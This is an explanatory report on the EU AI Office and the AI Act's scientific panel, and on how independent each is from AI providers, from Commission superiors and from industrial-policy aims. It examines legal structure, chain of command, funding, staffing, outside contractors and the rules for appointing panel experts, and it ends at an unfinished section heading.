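# The EU AI Office and the AI Act's Scientific Panel: How Independent Are They?

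## What are the AI Office and the scientific panel, and what would independence mean for them?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. It works under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The scientific panel is a group of 60 outside experts who advise the Office. The panel can also decide by majority vote to send the Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a model.

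Both bodies assess the dangers of AI. Some of their judgements could cost a company a great deal of money or cause a dispute between the Commission and a foreign government, so it matters who can put pressure on the people making them.

### The AI Act in brief

Most of the AI Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished tools and products, and sorts them by how much harm their use could do. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan, are legal under certain conditions. For many chatbots and image generators, the only duty is to disclose that AI is at work, and most other systems carry few duties.

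The AI Office deals mainly with general-purpose AI models, which the Act covers in a separate chapter. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archive's copy of the law as first passed, defines these as models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. A model's provider is the company or other body that develops it and places it on the EU market, wherever that body is based. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. These requirements are lighter for open-source models.

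Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because the Act treats these models as posing systemic risk. This is a large-scale risk, specific to models of that class, of damage to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through all the products built on one model. Providers must test these models (including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and keep the models and their hardware secure.

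Under Article 51, a model can fall into this class in two ways. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second is by a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, made either on the Commission's own initiative or after a qualified alert from the panel. The Commission considers criteria in an annex to the Act, including the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users.

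For the first route, the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion additions or multiplications). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By that rule, a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

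A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model reaches the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold by the second route. Checking a model against the threshold is arithmetic, but nearly every other part of the process depends on judging what the model can do. Expert findings can influence those judgements, so pressure on the experts could change the Commission's decisions.

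### Timeline

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026.

In the year between, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, but without formal powers. Now it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027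 to comply.

The scientific panel was set up late. The Act's governance had to be in place by 2 August 2025, but the call for experts was still open the day before, according to the European Commission's notice *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025). The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, two months before the enforcement powers began (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

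The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a "simplification" law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It moved the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. As of early December 2026, the panel is six months old and the enforcement powers are four months old, so there is only a short record to judge.

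### Where the two bodies sit

The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes EU laws and enforces some of them itself. Twenty-seven commissioners, one from each member state, lead it under a president, currently Ursula von der Leyen. Commissioners are political appointees. National governments nominate them, and the European Parliament votes on them as a group. Below them, career officials work in departments called directorates-general, each roughly like a ministry and led by a director-general. The department for digital policy is DG CNECT, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Robust governance for the AI Act* places the AI Office inside it.

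The Office has no legal existence of its own. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and treats any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so when an article gives the Office a power, the Commission holds it. In practice, the Office is a group of officials with its own name and, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, more than 125 staff in six units.

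Three advisory bodies and the national authorities surround it. The table follows the 2024 text in AGORA's copy.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it does | What the Act provides on independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office | Commission staff | Enforces the rules on general-purpose models | Nothing in Article 64, the article on the Office |
| Scientific panel | Experts whom the Commission selects | Advises the Office, warns of systemic risks, helps national authorities on request | Experts must be independent of any provider and may not take instructions |
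| AI Board | One representative per member state | Advises the Commission and member states, gives opinions on qualified alerts | Must safeguard the "objectivity and impartiality" of its work |
| Advisory Forum | Industry, start-ups, civil society, academia, some EU agencies and standards bodies | Advises the Board and the Commission | Balance between commercial and non-commercial interests |
| National authorities | At least two per member state | Enforce most of the rules on AI systems | Must act "independently, impartially and without bias" |

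National authorities police most AI systems, and the Commission alone polices general-purpose models. The main exception dates from July 2026, when the Omnibus extended the Office's remit to some AI systems, including those embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. Member states have been slow to set up their side of enforcement. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, Marcelin counted eight of the 27 on the Commission's list of national contact points.

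The advisory bodies are less clearly separated from one another, partly because the Office is present in all of them. The Office provides the Board's secretariat, prepares its agenda and attends its meetings without a vote. The bodies are also in contact with one another. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a Forum meeting on 16 November at which the Board's chair, Jean Carberry, and the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, looked for ways to work together.

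### Independent of whom?

When the Commission appointed the panel and the Forum, it promised independent expertise from both in its press release, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). But companies have seats on the Forum, as the Act provides. A member who speaks for a company may be independent of the Commission but is plainly not independent of industry. For the AI Office and the panel, three kinds of independence need to be distinguished.

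Independence can mean independence from the companies under supervision. The obvious threat to it is financial ties, such as shares, research grants, and past or hoped-for jobs. *Article 68*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the panel's experts to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and each expert must publish a declaration of interests. The European Commission says most of the experts work in academia and the others work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society.

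The likelier threat to the independence of the Office's staff is closeness to the companies they supervise. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Office prefers to begin with dialogue and use its formal powers only for concerns that this does not resolve. The Office also works with leading developers to draw up codes of practice, which turn the Act's duties into detailed measures. It is hard to see how anyone could supervise these models without a lot of contact with the people who build them, but a supervisor that gets most of its information from a provider is not entirely independent of it.

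Independence from political superiors means that nobody higher up can tell the experts what to conclude or punish them for concluding otherwise. On paper, the panel has much more of this independence than the Office. The panel's experts "shall neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" when they carry out their tasks. Article 64 has no such sentence for the Office, whose staff work in a hierarchy that ends with a commissioner. Oddly, the Act makes independence a legal duty for national market surveillance authorities but has no matching clause for the Office, which supervises the most capable models. The panel's protection is limited too, since the Commission selects the experts and can renew their two-year terms, and the ban on instructions does not restrict whom it appoints.

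In the third sense, a finding is independent if it would have been the same whichever policy the Commission preferred. A finding is a claim about the world, such as that a certain model can help a novice write working malware, while a policy is a choice about what to do next, such as ordering a fix or waiting.

This kind of independence is the hardest to secure inside the AI Office, because the Office's tasks, as listed by the European Commission, include both investigating possible infringements and encouraging AI "ecosystems" that make the EU more competitive. An AI Safety unit and an AI Innovation and Policy Coordination unit belong to the same small organisation. Combining these roles gives people a motive to shade a finding, but the Office's structure doesn't show whether anyone has done so.

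A body can have one kind of independence and lack another. An official who owns no shares and has never worked in industry is independent of the companies but still has a boss. A professor whose laboratory depends on a provider's grant answers to nobody in Brussels but is compromised by the funding. A body under political control can also produce findings without political interference. Some national weather services, for example, belong to a ministry, but the minister is not expected to change their forecasts.

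More independence is not always better, either. Taking a widely used model off the EU market would be a political act with serious downsides, and one can reasonably argue that people who answer to a parliament should make that decision, rather than a panel of experts. But that argument doesn't justify altering the evidence behind the decision.

### Politicisation

Adjusting the evidence in that way is politicisation: changing, delaying, withholding or never commissioning an expert finding because of the policy it would support or hinder. Take an invented case. Staff at the AI Office test a model and conclude that it gives amateurs substantial help in making a dangerous virus. The Commission is in the middle of trade talks with the provider's home country. Five things might then happen:

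- Someone changes the finding. A manager replaces "substantial help" with "some help", with no new test behind the edit.
- Someone delays it. The wording stays as it was, but the report waits in a drawer until the negotiators have signed.
- Someone withholds it. The Office finishes the report and never shows it to the panel, the Board or the public.
- Nobody asks. Next year's testing plan leaves out biology, because everyone remembers the trouble it caused last time.
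- The expert self-censors. A panel member who would like a second term drops the paragraph on viruses from a draft opinion, though no one has requested it.

Overruling the experts is different. If a commissioner reads their warning, leaves it intact and openly decides to do nothing, the decision may be bad, but others can still use the finding.

The "because" is the hardest part to establish, since each of these things also happens for ordinary reasons. Reviewers correct drafts, evaluations run late, the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, and an office of about 125 people cannot test everything. An edit or a delay alone therefore shows little. Establishing the reason takes some sign of motive, such as an email, or a pattern in which only unwelcome findings are delayed.

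The five forms also leave very different traces. An edited report has an earlier draft, and a suppressed one can leak or be found through a request for documents. A test that nobody commissioned leaves no file, and a paragraph that an expert decided to leave out may exist only in that expert's memory. If the public record shows no interference, that is some evidence that nobody has rewritten or buried a report, but almost no evidence about the questions that nobody asked.

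## Who directs, funds and staffs the AI Office?

The European Commission created the AI Office on its own authority, about six months before the AI Act entered into force. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of digital policy, signed the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The decision makes the Office part of DG CNECT, subject to that department's annual management plan and to the Commission's internal processes. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states voted on the decision, and the Commission can revise it without asking them.

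Parliament and the member states could have made the Office more separate when they passed the Act later in 2024, but they left it largely unchanged. Article 3(47) defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and refers back to the January decision. Under Article 64, the Commission develops the EU's expertise in AI through the Office. Article 88 obliges the Commission to entrust enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models to the Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission". So the Commission can still decide how big the Office is, who leads it and which department it belongs to.

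Kroet (2024) described the AI Office as a restructuring of an existing Commission unit. Its head, Lucilla Sioli, had been an EU official since 1997 and was already the director for AI and digital industry.

### From the case handler to the commissioners

Suppose a specialist in the Office's AI Safety unit reads a provider's risk report, concludes that the provider has played down how much its model helps with cyberattacks, and thinks the Commission should fine the company. The posts above this specialist are real, and most of the names below come from the European Commission's *EUWhoiswho COM GA* (2025), the official staff directory of November 2025.

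1. The head of the AI Safety unit decides whether to pursue the matter. Since an appointment in December 2025, this has been Matthieu Delescluse. Sanctions are the business of another unit, Regulation and Compliance, as EUbusiness explained when the Office opened, so its lawyers would join at this point.
2. Sioli, as director, decides whether the case leaves the Office.
3. It then goes to Thomas Skordas, one of DG CNECT's deputy directors-general, and to Roberto Viola, who has been director-general since 2015.
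4. The responsible commissioner is Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for "tech sovereignty". She reads the file with her cabinet, the small political staff that every commissioner has.
5. The Commission's Legal Service and other departments with a stake in the matter comment on the draft. If the provider is American, the trade department is likely to want a say.
6. The 27 commissioners, known together as the College, take the decision. If they vote, they need a majority of their members, which is 14.

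The Act gives these powers to "the Commission" without saying who must sign, so general EU law determines who may use them. The College of commissioners can empower one commissioner to take routine measures in its name, and that commissioner can often delegate the task to a director-general. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a single commissioner could order the inspection of a company. But in *Commission v BASF* (1994), it held that only the whole College can decide to fine companies for an infringement. The commissioners must adopt the reasons as well as the result, and afterwards officials may correct only spelling and grammar.

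Both rulings concerned competition law, but they are probably a good guide to the AI Act. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that the Commission itself imposes the fines under Article 101. Christoph also compares the Act's procedure for settling a case through binding commitments from a provider to the one in competition law. If the Commission follows its competition practice, Viola or Virkkunen could sign the specialist's first request for documents under Article 91. An evaluation of the model under Article 92 could start in the same way. The College would have to decide on the fine, and probably also on an order under Article 93 to withdraw a model from the market, since such an order would be hard to present as routine management.

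The commissioners would have good reason to pay attention to fines, since Christoph calculates that the maximum for a company of Alphabet's size would exceed €9 billion. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report that von der Leyen and the other commissioners had yet to decide whether to toughen AI regulation, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm. The commissioners may legitimately weigh such harm when deciding on a fine, but not when deciding whether a company broke the rules.

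Yet the assessment and the proposed fine go to each level of approval in the same file. At each step, someone may lawfully send the draft back, ask for more evidence or leave it unanswered, and nothing in the Act makes the technical finding final before policy discussions begin. The protection in the BASF ruling starts only once the College has adopted its text. By then the specialist's wording has passed through at least five levels of management and politics. Most changes made along the way would probably be improvements, since lawyers and senior officials catch mistakes.

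### What binds the officials in this chain

Other laws already bind the Commission, so it matters less that the Act has no independence clause for the AI Office like the one in Article 70 for national authorities. The Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to be "completely independent" and forbids commissioners to take instructions from any government or other body. The Staff Regulations, the employment law for EU officials, contain a similar rule for everyone below the commissioners. Officials must do their work objectively and impartially, and they may not handle a matter in which they have a personal interest. For two years after leaving, they must notify the Commission of any new job, and it can forbid one that conflicts with its interests.

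The Office's staff have protections against companies and national governments that are about as good as those Article 70 requires, and in some respects more detailed. But the Staff Regulations' ban on instructions covers only those from outside an official's institution, so the Office's staff still take instructions from within the Commission.

An official who considers an order irregular can object, and if the objection is in writing, the superior must answer in writing. If the superior's own manager then confirms the order in writing, the official must carry it out unless it is manifestly illegal or breaches safety standards. An order to change "substantial help" to "some help" in a draft would rarely be manifestly illegal. Still, the procedure would leave a written record of who insisted on the change, which might discourage a manager from insisting.

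The EU has protected independence more strongly elsewhere without creating a separate agency. OLAF, its anti-fraud office, is part of the Commission, but the regulation governing its investigations forbids its director-general to take instructions about them from any government or EU institution, including the Commission. The director-general can take the Commission to court if it threatens that independence. Sioli has no equivalent protection, although the EU already had this model when it adopted the AI Act.

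### Promoting AI and supervising it

DG CNECT says on the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* page that it will "support, fund and regulate" digital technologies. The AI Office has had the same mix of jobs from the beginning. The January 2024 decision tasks it with supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI to promote the EU's competitiveness and growth.

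That side of the Office's work has grown since. The European Commission lists several programmes under the Office's name. The AI Continent action plan of April 2025 aims to turn Europe's research and traditional industries into strengths in AI, and the Apply AI strategy of October 2025 is meant to get more businesses, especially small ones, to use AI. GenAI4EU supports new uses of generative AI in 14 industrial sectors and the public sector. The Office's innovation unit has also worked on AI factories, which are publicly funded centres where start-ups and researchers can use supercomputers to train models.

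One argument against combining these jobs is that Sioli is responsible for both, and a bad finding about a widely used model makes it harder to persuade European firms to adopt AI. Even an honest director who spends the morning persuading hospitals to use AI may question an alarming test result more sceptically than a reassuring one. Similar worries led the US Congress in 1974 to split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors.

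It is less clear which developers the bias would favour. A wish to build up European industry could make the Office lenient towards Mistral, the French developer, and strict with its American competitors. But most of the strongest models are American, and if Europe adopts AI quickly, it will mostly adopt those, so the same department could also have a motive to be lenient with all developers.

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that people who know how to train and run large models are scarce, and that DG CNECT already employs some of them in its research and supercomputing work. They can also argue that a department with money and programmes to offer has better contacts with developers than one that deals with them only when something has gone wrong. Companies also get more coherent guidance if the officials who write the rules work alongside those who advise start-ups on following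 them.

The need for shared expertise is a fairly strong argument for keeping specialists under the same management at the moment, because the Office struggles to recruit. But specialists can share knowledge while reporting to different managers. Coherence is useful in guidance, but test results don't need to agree with an industrial strategy.

DG CNECT's structure in November 2025 suggests that it could have separated supervision more from funding and promotion. Two directorates that enforce the EU's laws on online platforms reported to one deputy director-general, Renate Nikolay. The AI Office reported to another, Skordas, whose other directorates dealt with supercomputers, chips, quantum technology and future networks. Some of Nikolay's other directorates also had funding and promotion tasks, but DG CNECT had put the supervision of AI models in the part of the department that mostly builds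 and funds technology.

Senior staff also move between supervising AI and promoting it. Kilian Gross headed Regulation and Compliance and was the Office's deputy director until the Commission made him director for enabling and emerging technologies, according to MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025). That directorate's remit includes the infrastructure for AI factories, according to Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. Delescluse moved the other way. A month before his appointment to AI Safety, the staff directory listed him as acting head of the unit that coordinates research and deployment programmes, directly under Skordas. Such moves are normal in the Commission, which encourages its managers to rotate, and they spread knowledge. But they also mean that an official in charge of supervision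 may well expect to work on promoting AI in the next job.

In 2026 the Commission chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, a businessman who sat on the boards of C3.ai and Google Cloud, as its special envoy for industrial AI until March 2027. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reports that he will suspend those board roles during his term and that other safeguards cover his possible return to industry. Padovanews' *Hagemann Snabe’s Influence on EU Policy* reports that he may work with experts in the AI Office, but that a Commission spokesperson said his role concerned industrial use and innovation, not regulation. His role therefore formally excludes supervising Google's models, but the experts he may consult work for the same director as the people who supervise them.

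### Who pays

The January 2024 decision gave the Office no budget line of its own. Its permanent officials come from DG CNECT's existing staff or from transfers within the department. Money for its contract staff comes from the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU spending programme that ends in 2027. The part of that programme set aside for artificial intelligence covers the Office's operating costs, including supervision, and also pays for projects to develop and spread AI.

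Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the largest platforms pay an annual fee that covers the Commission's costs of supervising them. The AI Act has no such fee, so the department has to weigh each new post in AI supervision against its other needs.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the Office's budget at €46.5 million, using figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began with £100 million. The comparison is rough, because the institute does research and enforces no law, and the two sums may not cover the same period. But since the Office has to enforce a law as well as do its promotion work, one would expect it to need more money than the institute, and its budget is less than half of what the institute began with.

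Control over money also affects which tests the Office runs. If DG CNECT leaves a post for a biosecurity specialist empty, the Office will probably do fewer tests on biological risks, whether or not anyone intended that. Staff numbers are therefore worth examining closely.

### How many people supervise models?

Published figures for the Office's size vary widely, mainly because they count different things. According to Kroet, the plan in May 2024 was for 140 people, about 80 of whom had yet to be recruited. By December 2024 the Office had about 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act.

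Some of the later figures also cover the whole Office, including one that Virkkunen gave Parliament and Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Others cover only the supervisory units, including those in Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The highest figure, from Forkast, is a projection.

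| Date | Staff | What the figure counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office | Transformer |
| May 2026 | More than 125 | Whole Office | European Commission |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Whole Office, with over 40 in AI Safety | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | The unit that evaluates models | Stan |
| End of July 2026 | 71 | AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance together | Politis |
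| After current recruitment | About 165 | Whole Office, projected | Forkast |

About half of the Office's staff work in the two units that supervise and enforce. The rest work on subjects such as robotics, health and innovation, or in support roles. The "more than 140" that Virkkunen gave Parliament is accurate for the whole Office, but it is roughly double the number of people who could work on a case against a provider. The gap between 36 and "over 40" for AI Safety is small and could come from vacancies, or from a difference in whether the figures include people on loan from national governments.

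Reports seem to differ on when the Office's new staff will start. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the Commission was adding 38 people to the Office who would begin monitoring AI companies, which suggests they were about to start. According to Politis, the Commission has advertised contract posts in the two supervisory units and expects about 40 places to become available during 2027. The projected total of 165 staff also seems to add those 40 places to the older figure of 125. If the Office had 140 people in June, the total would be 180.

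Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models alone by 2030. The fairer comparison is with the 71 people in the two supervisory units, or about 111 once the new posts are filled. Even these figures overstate the staff working on general-purpose models, because Regulation and Compliance also works on banned practices and on coordination with member states. People sometimes compare the target with the Office's total staff instead, which makes it look nearly met. In September 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same 160 in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item.

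Politicians have complained as well. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people between them. Almost two years later, Uuk reports, Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Member states have also had doubts about the Office's staffing and budget, and in July 2026 the Omnibus added a clause on the Office's resources, Article 64(3), to the Act.

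None of this shows that anyone has kept the Office small to protect industry. Staff numbers have risen every year, and the Commission is still hiring. The New York Times report that Uuk summarises connects slow implementation of the Act with fears about competitiveness, but it mentions staffing and budget constraints as a separate obstacle. Much of the shortage has more ordinary causes.

### Pay, contracts and two empty chairs

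Transformer found salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's job advertisements. EU staff pay little tax, so these are good salaries by academic standards, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's pay scales limit how much more the Office can offer. Recruitment takes months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Candidates must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. The British institute can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, of whom about 90 were technical. At least two people left the AI Office to join it that year.

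The Office has still managed to hire some well-qualified people. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research institute RAND, was the first member of the safety unit. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the British institute.

Contract terms matter for independence as well as recruitment. Career officials are very hard to dismiss, which makes it safer for them to disagree with a superior. But the posts the Commission advertised in summer 2026 are for contract agents, who normally have fixed terms. An agent who wants a renewal has to stay on good terms with the managers who decide on it, and one who expects to leave may be thinking about a job at a provider. Some staff are on loan from member states. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* of Luca Massarelli, a technology specialist at the Office, lists him as a seconded national expert. Such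 experts must serve only the Commission during their secondment, but they usually remain employees of a national body and return to it afterwards. These pressures are weak, and many good scientists work on short contracts without biasing their results, but it is a little worrying that the posts closest to the evidence are often the least secure.

Two of the Office's most important posts stayed empty for a long time. It started work in June 2024 without a head of AI Safety or a lead scientific adviser (Agence Europe, *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office*, 2024). The safety post remained vacant for a year and a half before it went to Delescluse (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025). In the meantime, Sioli was acting head of the safety unit, according to the staff directory, so the person responsible for promoting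 AI also directly managed the people assessing its dangers. This was still the arrangement when providers first had legal duties under the Act.

The search for a scientific adviser took even longer. Applications closed in December 2024, and Euronews (2025) reported that the post was still empty the following May, despite dozens of applications. According to the advertisement, the adviser would lead the scientific approach to general-purpose AI across the Office's work and look after its "scientific rigor and integrity". In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel urged the Commission not to appoint one of its own officials. They argued that few officials would have the credentials and that a weak choice would put off other scientists.

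The Commission eventually did what they wanted on this point. In summer 2026 it chose an outsider for the scientific post, Alessandro Abate. He is an Oxford professor who works on verification, the mathematical study of whether a system will behave as intended. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes his field as at the heart of the Office's mandate. The managerial post is now filled too, by an official with two decades in digital policy.

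Abate's job carries the double mandate too. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he will support the Office's scientific assessment of models "alongside its work on AI innovation". The European Commission also lists him among the experts selected for the scientific panel, on a page that mentions a panel meeting of 9 October 2026. The list may only record the original selection, and he may have stepped down. If he holds both roles, the Office's Lead Scientific Advisor is also one of the 60 panel members whose task is to warn it from outside.

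### Outside contractors

The Office uses contractors to fill some of the gaps in its expertise. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reports that in late 2025 the Commission gave contracts to METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI for work on "loss of control", the risk that an AI system escapes human oversight. METR is a Californian non-profit that studies whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm, EquiStamp is an American company that looks for weaknesses in them, and Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks progress in the field. Part of the work is to build tools that officials can use to judge how the risk from powerful models is changing. The citizenship rule applies to staff but not to contractors, so the Office can also draw on American expertise that it could not easily hire.

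Contractors are outside the Commission's chain of command, and their reputations also depend on other clients. But they have ties to AI companies. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and evaluators of this kind generally need the companies' cooperation to study unreleased models. In most cases, the alternative would be an evaluator with no experience of such models. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

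The Commission's choice of METR is also modest evidence that it was not looking only for reassuring findings. METR's head, Beth Barnes, said on a podcast in 2025 that people should "freak out" about the risks of AI, and the Commission could have chosen a contractor less worried about them.

The Commission still decides which risks its contractors study. The contracts of late 2025 cover loss of control because the Commission put that risk in the specification, and contractors aren't paid to study risks it leaves out. Outsiders can at least see from public procurement records which risks the Commission has hired contractors to study. It is much harder for them to find out which tests DG CNECT chooses for its own staff to run.

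## Who chooses the panel's experts, and what protects their independence?

The Commission chose all 60 members of the scientific panel and wrote the rules they work under, although the members do not report to Sioli or Virkkunen. Most of those rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which supplies the details that Article 68 of the AI Act leaves open. Articles 3 to 13 of the regulation specify who can join the panel, who gives it work, who pays for that work and who publishes the results.

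### Appointment, renewal and dismissal

The Commission decides how many experts to appoint, up to 60, after consulting the AI Board. Candidates apply through an open call. According to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), the AI Office ran the first selection. One of its units received the applications, and its staff checked publications and other public information for conflicts of interest. The Office therefore helped choose the people whose job is to warn it. Published criteria make favouritism harder, but nobody outside the Commission has to approve the names. That weakens the panel's independence from political superiors, at least at the appointment stage.

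Nationality rules limit the Commission's choice. It must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU member state, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which also belong to the European Economic Area (EEA). It can leave a country out if no suitable candidate applies or if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of the 60.

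Member states had to approve the regulation and used that power to press for the quotas, according to Zenner (2025) in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. The quotas give governments little direct influence, because governments appoint no one and the experts serve in a personal capacity. Candidates may include a statement from a national authority in their applications, which gives governments a small informal role. The cap of three also slightly protects the experts' political independence by preventing any large country from dominating the panel.

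The regulation sets no criteria for renewing an expert's two-year term and no limit on how often the Commission can renew it. In 2028 officials could therefore quietly drop an expert who had embarrassed them. This weakens political independence and gives experts a reason to censor themselves, though probably a weak one for most members, who have other jobs and salaries. A single four-year term would remove that reason, but the panel would be slower to bring in people who know the newest models.

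The Commission may dismiss an expert who stops being independent of providers, fails to declare interests or breaks confidentiality. It may not dismiss an expert for an unwelcome opinion, which protects the experts' political independence and their findings. But the AI Office can dismiss an expert for breaching the independence rules, and the regulation provides no hearing or appeal. The call for experts adds a vaguer ground for dismissal, being "no longer capable of contributing effectively" to the panel's deliberations. A call cannot override a regulation, so an expert dismissed on this ground alone would have a good argument in court.

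At the start of each term, the members recommend a chair and a vice-chair by majority vote. The Commission makes the appointments, and the regulation does not require it to accept the recommendations. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Nicolas Moës, who has led the think tank The Future Society, and both now hold the posts. The choice of chair matters because the Commission must consult the chair before it assigns work. The vote gives the panel some political independence, because the Commission would have to overrule a majority of the members to appoint someone more compliant.

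### What counts as a tie to a provider

Under Article 10 of the regulation, independence from providers means that during their term experts may not work for a provider or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". It is unclear whether the quoted condition applies only to contracts or also to employment.

A ban on ties to AI providers needs some qualification, because anyone who pays for ChatGPT has a contract with OpenAI, and the Act's definition of a provider is broad enough to cover a university that releases its own chatbot. But the wording leaves the Commission to judge which contracts matter. If a company pays an expert to look for weaknesses in an unreleased model, officials might disagree about whether that contract disqualifies the expert or counts as useful experience.

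The call is stricter than the regulation because it bars every contract with a provider, without qualification, and applies the bar from the date of application. A court would follow the regulation if the two conflicted, but the Commission could still have used the stricter test when choosing candidates.

An earlier draft of the regulation had stricter rules on conflicts of interest. Experts could have no "financial or other interests" in a provider, and the Commission would select them for "absence of conflict of interest". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, quoted the draft in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). ICCL noticed that another passage required the Secretariat to consider possible conflicts when choosing experts for a task, which made little sense if nobody on the panel had any.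 The final text keeps that passage but drops both of the strict phrases.

As a result, shares in a provider, research grants and past jobs do not automatically disqualify an expert. The regulation sets no waiting period for experts who arrive from a provider or leave to join one. Article 10 therefore bars only the most direct kind of dependence on companies and leaves the rest to disclosure.

Every candidate must complete a declaration of interests covering the past five years of employment, consultancy, unpaid posts, seats on advisory bodies and research support, including support for the expert's institution. Candidates must also list current investments above €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the panel's field, patents that the panel's work might affect, positions they have publicly defended, and relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents. They do not have to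 state how large a grant was or what a shareholding is worth.

Officials then decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as missing certain meetings or abstaining from certain votes. Article 68, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts. The Office has good reason to be strict about an expert's ties to companies, which could discredit its cases, but less reason to worry about ties to the Office itself.

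The Commission publishes the experts' declarations with their biographies, but this protects independence from companies only if people read the declarations. The call provides for technical measures to keep the forms out of search results, and for displaying them only while the expert remains on the panel. Privacy is a fair reason for these limits, because the forms can contain details about relatives. However, a journalist who wants to compare a former member's new employer with an old declaration will need to have saved a copy.

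### Who the members are

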